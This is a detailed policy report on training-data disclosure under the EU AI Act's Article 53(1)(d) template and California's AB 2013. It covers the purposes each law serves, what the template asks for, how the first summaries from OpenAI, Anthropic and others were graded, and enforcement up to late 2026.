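# Conflicts among the purposes of training-data disclosure for AI models

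## What must developers disclose about training data, and for what purposes?

Training data is all the content that a developer uses to build an AI model. It includes the text, images, audio, video and computer code used in the first large-scale training run, and the smaller sets of examples and human judgements used afterwards to shape the model's behaviour. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has required developers to publish an account of this content since August 2025, and a California law, AB 2013, has done so since January 2026. Different groups of lawmakers and campaigners have, at different times, proposed many purposes for these public documents, from helping novelists enforce their copyright to helping companies check a model for bias. Neither law provides a separate public document for each purpose.

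### Where training data comes from, and why outsiders cannot see it

Most of the disclosure rules concern general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Developers usually train these models on data from several kinds of source, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sorts by origin. Crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they reach, collect web content for the developer. Public datasets are collections that others have compiled and put online for free download. Many are also web crawls, such as the snapshots of Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. Licensed data comes under contract from publishers and other rights holders, and other private datasets come from data brokers. User data includes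 the questions people type into a chatbot and what they write on the same company's other services. Synthetic data is the output of another AI model, and training a new model on such output to reproduce an existing model's abilities is called distillation. Other sources include books the developer has scanned and answers and ratings from paid workers.

The largest size band for text on the EU form starts at 10 trillion tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. A person reading English nonstop at 250 words a minute would need more than 50,000 years to read that much.

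Almost none of this content is stored in readable form in the finished model. During training, a program has the model predict a piece of the data, such as the next word of a sentence, measures the error, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Each document slightly changes billions of parameters that every other document also changes, and the finished model contains no index of sources. Asking the model about its training can't replace an index, because the model predicts an answer rather than searching a record.

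Models can memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them, as Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) point out in *Sufficiently detailed*, a policy brief from the think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation. If a model reproduces a long passage from an obscure book word for word, the passage was very probably in the training data, though perhaps as a quotation in someone else's work. But a model that never reproduces a book may still have trained on it.

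That leaves the developer's own records, if they exist. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's legislative analysis *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) quotes an article by Jack Hardinges and colleagues in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Citing earlier work, they reported that many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information and copyrighted material in it. The same passage notes that in 2023 OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the dataset for GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

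### What Article 53(1)(d) requires

A single clause in the consolidated text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires every "provider" of a general-purpose model (the Act's word for the developer) to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers' three other main duties under Article 53 are to provide technical documentation to regulators who request it, provide information to companies that build on the model, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Only the summary has to be public. Developers who release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary.

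Recital 107 gives guidance on what "sufficiently detailed" means. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They give the legislators' reasons and guide interpretation, but create no duties of their own. According to Recital 107, the summary should help anyone with a legitimate interest, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and it must take account of trade secrets, which are information that has commercial value because its holder keeps it secret. The summary could, for example, list the main datasets and give a narrative explanation of the other sources.

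These phrases conflict because the recital calls for enough detail for people to enforce their rights and, in the same sentence, restricts that detail. Developers should mention every kind of source without giving much technical description of any, but enforcing a right usually depends on more detail. A photographer who suspects a developer of copying her pictures gains little from learning that the training data included photography.

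The European Commission resolved this by requiring specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights in a meaningful way. It ruled out any duty to identify individual works, on the ground that a list of works would go beyond a "summary". A year earlier, Warso and colleagues had read the recital more generously. For them the summary had to avoid complexity that would defeat its readers, but it still needed enough technical detail to be useful to experts. (They put the words "overly technical" in quotation marks. The recital's own phrase is "technically detailed", which suits their reading less well.)

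The Commission has the stronger argument on individual works, since a complete inventory is not a summary in any ordinary sense and the recital's examples are all whole collections. But a summary could still be much less detailed than an inventory and much more detailed than a page of generalities. Neither the article nor the recital sets the level of detail within that range, but the Commission did in the template.

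### The five purposes in the Commission's notice

The European Commission lists the interests that the summary should serve, beginning with intellectual property. As Warso and colleagues explain, EU copyright law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, if they had lawful access to the work and the rights holder had not opted out. Authors and publishers are supposed to use the summary to judge whether a developer met those conditions. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works went into the model. A publisher that suspects a violation after reading the summary therefore has to make inquiries, negotiate or sue.

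Disclosure is also meant to support data protection. EU law lets individuals see the personal data that a company holds about them, correct it, and in some circumstances have it deleted, but they can hardly use those rights if they do not know that the company has their data. The European Commission hopes a summary will help by describing in one place what the developer scraped from the web and what it collected from its own users. The summary alone is of limited use to individuals. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers must describe the services from which they took user data but need not disclose any personal information. A user can learn that a company trains on chatbot conversations, but must then ask the company about their own. The notice adds that consumer rights "may also be relevant", without explaining how.

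For non-discrimination and for linguistic and cultural diversity, the notice assigns the work to companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products. They should be able to assess how diverse the training data is and take measures where it falls short. A firm making a recruitment tool, for example, might see that a model's data was overwhelmingly English and test the tool more carefully on applications in Polish. This paragraph of the notice gives no role to the people who might suffer the discrimination. Warso and colleagues had wanted the summary to help people who had already been harmed to bring a complaint and work out who was responsible.

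The fourth heading covers disclosure for researchers and rests on the freedom of science in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Disclosure should let universities and other organisations evaluate a model's limitations and the risks that come with its data. Warso and colleagues add that researchers need it for replication, since nobody can repeat an experiment on a model whose training data is undocumented.

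The last purpose is competition, and the Commission's intended readers are users and other companies. Its examples are whether a developer distilled someone else's model, which a rival would like to know, and whether it trained on its own customers' data, which a business worried about becoming dependent on one supplier would like to know. The competitive harm in the 2024 brief was instead that secrecy helped large developers win preferential deals with publishers and kept smaller firms from learning where to find good data.

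The five do not have equal standing. According to the notice, transparency "should help" rights holders, who need the information to exercise a fundamental right, but only "may" help every other group. Recital 107 likewise singles out only copyright holders. A publisher therefore has stronger text to rely on than someone who wants more detail for research or for a bias audit (an examination of whether data or a model treats groups of people unfairly).

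### How a copyright demand became a general duty

This imbalance reflects the history of the clause. According to Warso and colleagues, it began as a European Parliament amendment that responded to organisations representing authors and other rights holders in the creative industries. The duty had grown by the time the Act became law. Open Future's *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency* (2024), the announcement accompanying the brief, describes a requirement demanded by copyright organisations that had "since been expanded into a broader transparency obligation".

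Much of that expansion depends on the word "including" in Recital 107. The legislators referred to parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, but did not name the others. The 2024 brief was an attempt to name them before the Commission wrote its template. Besides copyright, it listed privacy, scientific freedom, non-discrimination, cultural and linguistic diversity, fair competition, consumer protection and the rights of children. Thirteen months later, the Commission's notice covered all of these except children's rights. This does not show that the brief caused the Commission to include them, because the Commission had received more than 430 responses to its consultation and later received comments from 111 stakeholders.

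The brief's proposals on detail had less success. Its blueprint for the template would have required developers to state what percentage of the training data each dataset made up, the legal basis for using personal data, and the methods and cut-off points they used for data filtering, the removal of chosen material before training. The Commission's template leaves out the exact mix of sources and requires little information about filtering beyond the removal of illegal content. The number of purposes grew, while trade secrets and the word "summary" limited how much developers must disclose. A purpose is easy to add to an explanatory notice, but developers object to another mandatory field in the form because it burdens them.

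### California's AB 2013

California enacted its law on 28 September 2024. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the statute as *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). The law covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public, whether or not users pay for it. It applies to systems released since 1 January 2022. Developers must post the documentation on their websites before they make a system available, and again before each substantial modification. "Training" includes testing, validation and fine-tuning, so the law also covers data that a developer used only to measure a system's performance.

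The statute lists twelve categories of information. Six call for some description:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, for which a range is enough
- the types of data points
- the period in which the data was collected
- the dates on which the developer first used the datasets

The other six begin with "whether", and a developer can answer most of them in a sentence:

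- whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers that no longer identifies anyone
- whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified it, and for what purpose
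- whether the developer used synthetic data

The bill's requirements became less demanding before it passed. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced a requirement to describe each dataset with the present standard, a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined in June 2024 still applied to AI systems in general and required sample values from the data and a description of any cleaning. The final law covers only generative systems, does not require sample values, and requires developers to report whether they cleaned the data and why. A 2025 housekeeping act, which AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) reproduces, did not change the twelve categories.

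AB 2013 does not define a "high-level" summary, so it is unclear how much detail developers must give. California had issued no guidance on the term when Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) appeared that January. By then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued to overturn the law. Ervin Cohen & Jessup argue that a single summary of all the datasets may defeat the law's purpose, because a list of suppliers would not tell readers which data each one supplied.

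The statute doesn't state its purpose, so its aims must be drawn from the legislative record. The bill's author, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, presented it as a consumer measure. In a statement quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, she said consumers would use the documentation to decide whether they trust a system, compare it with its competitors, and guard against its shortcomings. In its own analysis, the committee added concerns about bias, "hallucinations" (confident false statements by a model), privacy and copyright. The California Labor Federation supported the bill on behalf of workers, whose employers may use AI to hire and evaluate them.

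Chamber of Progress, an industry group, opposed the bill, arguing that disclosure would stifle competition by exposing business strategies. The EU, by contrast, officially cites competition as a reason for disclosure. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because disclosure helps newcomers find good data by showing where others found theirs, but it hurts the company that spent money finding it.

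### Dangerous capabilities

Neither law makes it a purpose of the public document to support a dangerous-capability assessment, that is, a judgement of whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon. Article 53(1)(d) states no purpose, and Recital 107 is about rights under Union law. The closest the European Commission comes is the hope, in its paragraph on research, that academics will evaluate "potential risks and harms associated with the data used". That phrase would have to be stretched to cover weapons, and nothing in the notice suggests that the Commission meant it to. The template suggests that it did not, because developers must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but the instructions expressly leave out data selection that serves to increase a model's capability.

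AB 2013, codified in sections 3110 and 3111 of California's Civil Code, does not mention dangerous capabilities either. It also exempts systems whose sole purpose is security, systems that only operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. One of its disclosure categories could still incidentally reveal relevant facts, because a developer that removed virology papers to limit its model's knowledge of pathogens would have to report that it had modified the data and why.

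The European omission is easy to understand because the AI Act addresses severe harm elsewhere. Developers of the most advanced models have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office can obtain technical documentation that the public never sees. Training data affects what a model can do, so safety researchers have good reason to read the public summaries. But the summaries were designed for other readers, and neither law entitles researchers to more detail on safety grounds.

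### The timetable

The EU duty took effect on 2 August 2025, nine days after the Commission published the template. A developer must publish the summary by the time it places a model on the EU market. By then the main training is over, so a rights holder who finds a problem can only complain after the fact. If the developer keeps training the model on new data that requires changes to the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

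The AI Office could not enforce these rules for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), officials can request information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They sent their first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

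Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may omit information that they cannot recover, or could recover only with disproportionate effort, if they state and justify the gaps.

In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main obligations for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for training-data summaries. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) does not amend Article 53, which requires the summaries. It does change Articles 111 and 113, which contain the Act's transitional periods and starting dates, but those changes concern other provisions.

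California gave developers of older systems less time than the EU did. Its deadline of 1 January 2026 applied to systems released since the start of 2022. A chatbot released in 2023 and still available therefore needed public documentation in California nineteen months before the EU deadline for a model of the same age. But AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, and when it took effect, Goodwin could not yet tell how the state planned to enforce it.

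## What does the EU template ask for, and what have developers published?

The template is a six-page form in three sections. The developer describes the training data and model as a whole, then describes the data source by source, and finally explains how it handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. To protect trade secrets, the European Commission varied the level of detail by source, requiring the most about data that anyone can already download and the least about data that developers licensed.

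### Size, content and language

For each modality (text, images, audio or video), the developer ticks one of three size ranges and describes the content in general terms, such as fiction, press articles or source code. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. Maynard, who maintains a dataset of published summaries, compared eleven entries and found six models above 10 trillion tokens, five in the middle range and none in the lowest. Because the top range has no ceiling, an open model with three billion parameters, very small by current standards, fell into the same range as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Open Future, whose own blueprint had called for exact figures, criticises these broad ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

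The ranges cover all sources together and the form leaves out the exact mix, so a reader cannot tell whether scraped pages make up 5 percent or 95 percent of a model's text.

The fields on languages and on regional or demographic features are the most relevant to a company worried about bias. The developer has to describe the languages, especially the EU's official ones, but has to describe the demographic features only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. A firm adapting a model for Latvian customers could learn that the data includes Latvian, but the developer doesn't have to say how much.

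### Public datasets

For every "large" public dataset, the developer gives the name and a link. If it used only part of the dataset, it explains in general terms how it chose that part. A researcher can download the same files, search them for a name or a poem, and count how often each language appears. No other required field leads outsiders to the data, which makes this one the most useful for research and bias audits.

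A dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of the same modality that the developer used, measured after filtering. A hypothetical corpus of 200,000 books with 100,000 tokens each contains 20 billion tokens. If the developer's public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens, the corpus is 0.2 percent of that total, so the developer need not name it and can give a general description of the smaller datasets instead. The corpus would need more than 3 million books of the same length to exceed the threshold of 300 billion tokens.

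A smaller developer with a pool of 500 billion tokens would have to name the same 200,000 books, because they would make up 4 percent of that pool. A developer that uses more public data can therefore leave larger datasets unnamed.

The Commission forbids developers from splitting a dataset to keep the parts below the threshold, but it has no rule for a developer that uses many separate datasets. If a developer used forty public datasets of equal size, each would make up 2.5 percent of the public pool, and the developer wouldn't have to name any of them. Outsiders can't check whether a dataset is below the threshold, because developers don't have to publish the size of the pool.

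### Data from other companies

The developer states whether it licensed data from rights holders or their representatives and, if so, ticks the modalities covered. It doesn't have to name the publishers or the works. The Commission reasons that the rights holders are parties to the contract, so they already know their data was licensed. That holds for a newspaper group that negotiated its own deal, but it is weaker for a freelance journalist whose articles were licensed with the rest of the archive. It doesn't apply to researchers or auditors, who had no part in the contract.

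For other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, the developer must name the main ones only if they are already publicly known. The Commission does not define "publicly known". The developer describes the rest by modality, language and the nature of the content, such as personal data or copyrighted works. This description could at least alert a data protection authority that the developer had acquired personal data.

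### Scraped websites

A developer that scrapes the web, or has someone do it on its behalf, must name its crawlers and state their purpose and the months they collected data. It must also describe how they behave, for example whether they respect paywalls and robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to avoid. The developer then describes the kinds of sites scraped and lists the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content taken, which is the form's most specific requirement. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

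Suppose a large and a small developer each scrape 1,000,000 domains. The large one must list 100,000 and leaves out 900,000. The small one would have to list 5 percent, or 50,000, but its list is capped at 1,000, so it leaves out 999,000. The cap limits the list of any small developer that scrapes more than 20,000 domains.

Because the ranking is by size, the list would probably include the big newspapers, forums and document-sharing sites but not a poet's website or a village newspaper, even if the crawler copied every word of both. If the large developer also took an average of 1,000 pages from each listed domain and 10 from each unlisted one, the list would cover 100 million of 109 million pages, or 92 percent of the content but only 10 percent of the sites. That would give a researcher a good picture of what the model mostly trained on. The owner of a small site would probably learn nothing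 from the list and have to ask the developer, which the Commission encourages but does not require to answer.

An individual may learn little even from a listed domain. Entries appear only in the form "example.com", so a blogger on a shared hosting platform sees only the platform's name, and a novelist whose book someone uploaded to a document-sharing site sees only the site's name.

The requirement also has a large gap. It covers only pages scraped by or for the developer, and a Common Crawl snapshot counts as a public dataset. A developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl would therefore name the archive, link to it and list no domains. Anyone can look up which domains the archive contains, but developers normally filter out much of it and need to explain their selection only in general terms.

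### User data, synthetic data and other sources

The developer answers two yes-or-no questions about user data, one on whether it trained on conversations with the model and one on whether it trained on data from its other services. It then describes the services. Customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose is exempt. People can use the answers to find out which company to approach with a data protection request.

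A developer that trained on synthetic data must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and link to their summaries where these exist. A company could learn from this whether a rival had distilled its model. If the data came from a model that never reached the market, the developer must give some information about that model, including a general description of its training data where rights holders may need it. Without this rule, a developer could train a private model on pirated books, train the public model on the private one's output, and leave the books out of the summary.

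A final field covers everything else, and a short narrative description is enough.

### Opt-outs, illegal content and data selection

Section 3 of the form covers data processing. Developers describe how they identified and respected opt-outs from text and data mining, including the technical signals they honoured, and state whether they signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. A publisher could use the answer on opt-outs to judge whether its own method of opting out was one the developer recognised. Developers also describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content, for example with keyword lists or classifiers (programs that sort content into categories). The Commission's examples of illegal content are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works.

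The section leaves out data selection that affects capability, so a developer doesn't have to explain which pages it judged good enough to keep, how often it repeated textbooks, or how it balanced computer code against conversation. It also wouldn't have to mention removing virology papers, because the papers are legal, though it could do so in an optional field. California would require it to mention the removal.

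Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the European and Californian laws leave hidden the practices, standards and reasons that shape AI systems. This objection is strong for bias and safety, where how a developer filtered the data can matter more than which sources it used. It is weaker for copyright, because an author mainly wants to know whether the developer copied their work.

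### The first summaries

The large developers were slow to use the template. In late 2025, OpenAI, Google and Mistral were still describing their training data in short passages of other documents, well below the template's standard, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In March 2026, seven months after the duty to publish summaries took effect, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any, according to Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026).

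Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched systematically for summaries, first with search engines and AI search tools, then by hand through model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries. They then used an index of open-source models to find other developers.

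The paper reports five documents found by 12 January 2026 (the date in its abstract; the body gives 20 January). Four were labelled as summaries. The fifth, a file in Microsoft's Phi-4 repository, resembled the template but did not mention the AI Act.

The documents were scored on up to 242 items, each tied to a piece of information in the template or to the document itself. Each item earned 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplied by a weight for its importance. "Transparency" combined clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. "Usefulness" combined accessibility and comprehension, and was meant to measure whether readers could act on the information. Items that did not apply were excluded, but optional fields counted as mandatory, to reward developers who volunteered more.

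| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Bielik lost points because it referred readers to outside papers for its list of public datasets. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information."

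These percentages look more precise than they are. The authors chose the weights, and one evaluator scored each document while a second checked the result, so the study doesn't measure how much two independent evaluators would differ. The paper describes the overall figures as averages of the section scores, but a plain average would put SmolLM's usefulness at 69.8 percent instead of 86.0. Gahntz had also co-written the 2024 brief that proposed a more demanding blueprint, which the Commission did not adopt. None of this would account for a gap as large as the one between Apertus and Phi-4.

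A high grade means that a developer completed the form well, but readers may still learn little about the data. Bria AI got 100 percent for transparency on every type of source, but it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires almost nothing about that. The questions about the usefulness of the scraping section did not apply to SmolLM or Apertus, and Bielik scored 51 percent on them. The study therefore tested the domain list, probably the most contentious field in the form, on very little material.

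The team has continued the work online in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which listed 80 summaries by 2 December 2026, 64 of them graded. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which the team had found none. Fourteen of these were Google's, six Anthropic's and four OpenAI's. The count is preliminary. One summary can cover several models, and developers publish summaries in such different places that finding them has been the team's largest challenge.

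The best grades went mostly to small developers of open models, many of them European, such as the French company Pleias, which got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI mostly got a C or C+ for transparency and between D+ and C for usefulness. A likely explanation is that developers of open models compete partly on openness and have already published much of what the form requires. A shortage of money or staff can't explain the pattern.

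### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.5 by 26 June, the date of the version that AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) evaluates. OpenAI last updated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) on 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) on 30 July, days before the AI Office could begin enforcement.

Two later documents show how the largest developers now complete the form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July.

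| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl; unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Licensed data | "Other"; text, image, video, audio | Yes; text, image |
| Other private datasets | Yes; none named | Yes; none named |
| Crawler and period | GPTBot; about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot; March 2024 to July 2026 |
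| Top scraped domains | Kinds of site only | Kinds of site only |
| Conversations with the model | No | Yes |
| Other user data | Yes; products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Yes; chats and coding sessions, from users who allow it or send feedback |
| Models that produced synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4; unnamed specialised models | Types of model only; some unreleased Anthropic models |
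| Other sources | Data created by OpenAI and its vendors, including with experienced professionals | "Acquired physical texts" |

Neither company lists its top domains, although the European Commission tells rights holders in its FAQ that they will receive a list of the top 10 percent of scraped domains. OpenAI describes technical repositories, government resources, document-hosting services, community sites and regional portals. Anthropic mentions technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, document-sharing sites and mathematics sites. It adds that the data includes domains ending in .com, .org and .net, as almost any collection of websites would. A publisher cannot tell from either description whether its own site is among the top domains.

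In its answer on public datasets, OpenAI ticks text, images, video and audio, but the only large dataset it names is Common Crawl, and only for text. Under the 3 percent rule, a developer that used 33 or fewer public video datasets must have used at least one large one, because 33 equal shares are each slightly above 3 percent. OpenAI's answer can be complete only if it used at least 34 public datasets each for images, video and audio, with none above the threshold. This is possible, but the datasets would have to be unusually similar in size.

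The answers about user data are easy to misread. OpenAI answers no to the question about interactions with "the AI model" and yes to the one about its other products, where it names ChatGPT and Codex. The first answer is no plausibly because GPT-6 Astra was not yet public, so there were few conversations with it to use. Someone who read only that answer could conclude that OpenAI does not train on people's chats, but it may do so, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs.

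OpenAI's reported crawling period begins more than two years before the company was founded in December 2015, which suggests that the data includes pages someone else collected. OpenAI does not explain the start date.

OpenAI volunteers more about opt-outs than Anthropic does. It says it also applies some opt-out signals to public web datasets and consults a US government list of piracy sites when deciding which domains to exclude. Anthropic writes that ClaudeBot respects robots.txt "where appropriate", without defining the exception, and links to a help page for details. Anthropic now states there that it began recognising a further machine-readable opt-out signal on 30 October 2026. The company can change the linked page at any time, so readers of the July summary may find a policy that did not apply when ClaudeBot collected the data.

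The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* gives Anthropic's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary scored 100 percent for consistency and 40 percent for completeness. The evaluators found the description of the crawler adequate, but the description of the data it collected not detailed enough.

The form has still led companies to disclose more than they did before. OpenAI (2026) described the data sources for GPT-5.5 in one sentence of its April 2026 system card, a technical document published with the model. That sentence listed public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. The later summary for GPT-6 Astra adds size ranges, a named dataset, crawling dates and the names of the models that generated synthetic data.

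Anthropic's record is more mixed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that rates developers' openness, includes a question about how each company acquired its data. For the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card, which mentions data-labelling services and paid contractors. The summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions neither, although the template gives human-labelled data as an example of "other sources". The summary does add Common Crawl, the size ranges and the physical texts.

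### Why the answers are short

Neither company explains in its summary why it gave no domain list. In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. The 10 percent rule had already caused confusion when the template came out, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

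The Commission's own wording is partly to blame. Its notice describes the requirement as a summary of the top domains "in a summarised narrative form", and Recital 107 allows developers to provide the whole summary as a narrative. A developer could therefore argue that a paragraph about kinds of websites is enough, but the case for a list is much stronger. The form itself calls for a list of domain names, gives "example.com" as the pattern and suggests a downloadable file, which a paragraph would not need.

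The Commission says it kept other parts of the form brief to protect trade secrets about exactly how developers curate data and train models, and to spare developers unnecessary work. Both reasons help explain the short answers on licensed and private data, where the template requires little.

Developers probably also have legal reasons for caution that they would not state in a public form. If a developer published a list of 100,000 domains, the site owners might check whether they had opted out. On licensing, OpenAI does not answer yes or no. It adds a box marked "Other" and explains that its broad partnerships may include access to non-public archives, but that it does not pursue them solely for publicly available data. This answer may reflect similar caution, since a company that trains on public web pages without a licence has good reason not to suggest that it needed one.

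### Statements under California's AB 2013

California's law requires the same developers to publish a second document. It has no equivalent of the EU's domain list, but developers must state directly whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material. The EU form has no tick box for either. Someone studying a particular model can therefore learn more from both documents than from either alone.

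The Californian document can at best give an individual artist a lead on whether her work was used. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok was trained on one of her drawings. She may find the source of a dataset and when the data was collected, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

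Model Republic's blog post *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticizes Anthropic's statement, mainly on the grounds that AI wrote it. The post argues that companies should follow the spirit of the law, which was to give the public a deeper understanding of the data, instead of only meeting its formal requirements. It also criticizes the law for requiring developers to disclose when they first used a dataset but not whether the data contains information about biological weapons or material from the tests used to evaluate models. Those omissions matter far more for assessing dangerous capabilities than the dates do.

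xAI has taken different approaches to the two laws. It published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, which the AI Accountability Lab graded C on both measures, while continuing to fight AB 2013 in court. A federal judge refused to block California temporarily from enforcing the law against the company. xAI argued its appeal on 18 November 2026, and ten days later the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI.

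### Enforcement since August 2026

On 7 August, five days after the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Euractiv published an article headlined "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures". Later that month, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Euractiv recalled that many developers had provided only cursory information about their training data, or none.

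The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, notes that they were less simple than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security and safety. Separately, officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these requests went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request can expect another, and then a fine for not replying.

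Virkkunen described missing forms and unanswered questions but did not mention developers that published a form without a required list, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did. OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra nine days after the first requests, still without a domain list. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said the AI Office was still investigating the summaries. No fine or corrective order is publicly known.

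## How much detail does each purpose need?

Even a complete list of scraped domains, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published, would answer only some of the questions that readers of a training-content summary have. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the minimum a developer would have to disclose for each purpose and compares it with what the laws require.

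### Five levels of disclosure

The Stanford team sorts disclosures into five levels by what the developer provides. Readers get a description of the data at the first two levels and some kind of access to it at the other three.

- A dataset description covers what the data contains and how the developer processed it. For example, a developer might report 2 trillion tokens of web text, with duplicates and adult content removed.
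- A supply-chain description covers how the data reached the developer, including licences, consent, vendors and the people who did the labelling. An example is a statement that a named contractor's staff rated 40,000 answers for $9 an hour.
- A membership query gets a yes or no about one item. A novelist submits a chapter and learns whether it was in the training data.
- Partial access gives the reader some of the data, such as a random sample of 100,000 web pages, or the instructions that the developer used to generate synthetic data.
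- Full access gives the reader everything used in at least one stage of development, as when the developer of an open model posts its whole fine-tuning dataset for download.

A higher level of detail doesn't always include the information in the lower ones. Someone with full access to the data can answer any membership query and draw any sample, but can't learn from the files what the labellers earned or whether anyone consented.

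A sample is also nearly useless for checking whether a dataset contains a particular document. A random sample of 100,000 documents from a dataset of 10 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including any particular one. But the same sample is very good for estimating proportions. If 1 percent of the documents in the dataset are in Polish, the sample will contain about 1,000 of them, and 95 times out of 100 the estimate will be within 0.06 percentage points of the true figure.

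### Matching purposes to levels

The first two columns of this table condense Shen and colleagues' list. The third compares that list with the EU template and California's AB 2013. The last row adds dangerous-capability assessment, which is not on their list.

| What the reader wants to know | Minimum disclosure | Must developers publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data include personal information? | Dataset and supply-chain descriptions | California: yes or no. EU: in part |
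| Does it include my name or likeness? | Membership query | No |
| Did the developer use diverse sources? | Dataset and supply-chain descriptions | In part |
| Is the data representative of the population? | Partial or full access | No, though the EU requires links to large public datasets |
| Does it include my work? | Membership query | No |
| Did the developer license the data? | Supply-chain description | Yes or no, in both |
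| Did a rival train on my model's output? | Supply-chain description | EU: names of models on the market. California: only whether the developer used synthetic data |
| Does it include the questions used to test the model? | Membership query | No |
| Did the workers who prepared it get fair pay? | Supply-chain description | No |
| Could it give the model dangerous capabilities? (added) | Dataset description for a forecast; full access or a targeted search to check the filtering | California: whether and why the developer cleaned the data. EU: no |

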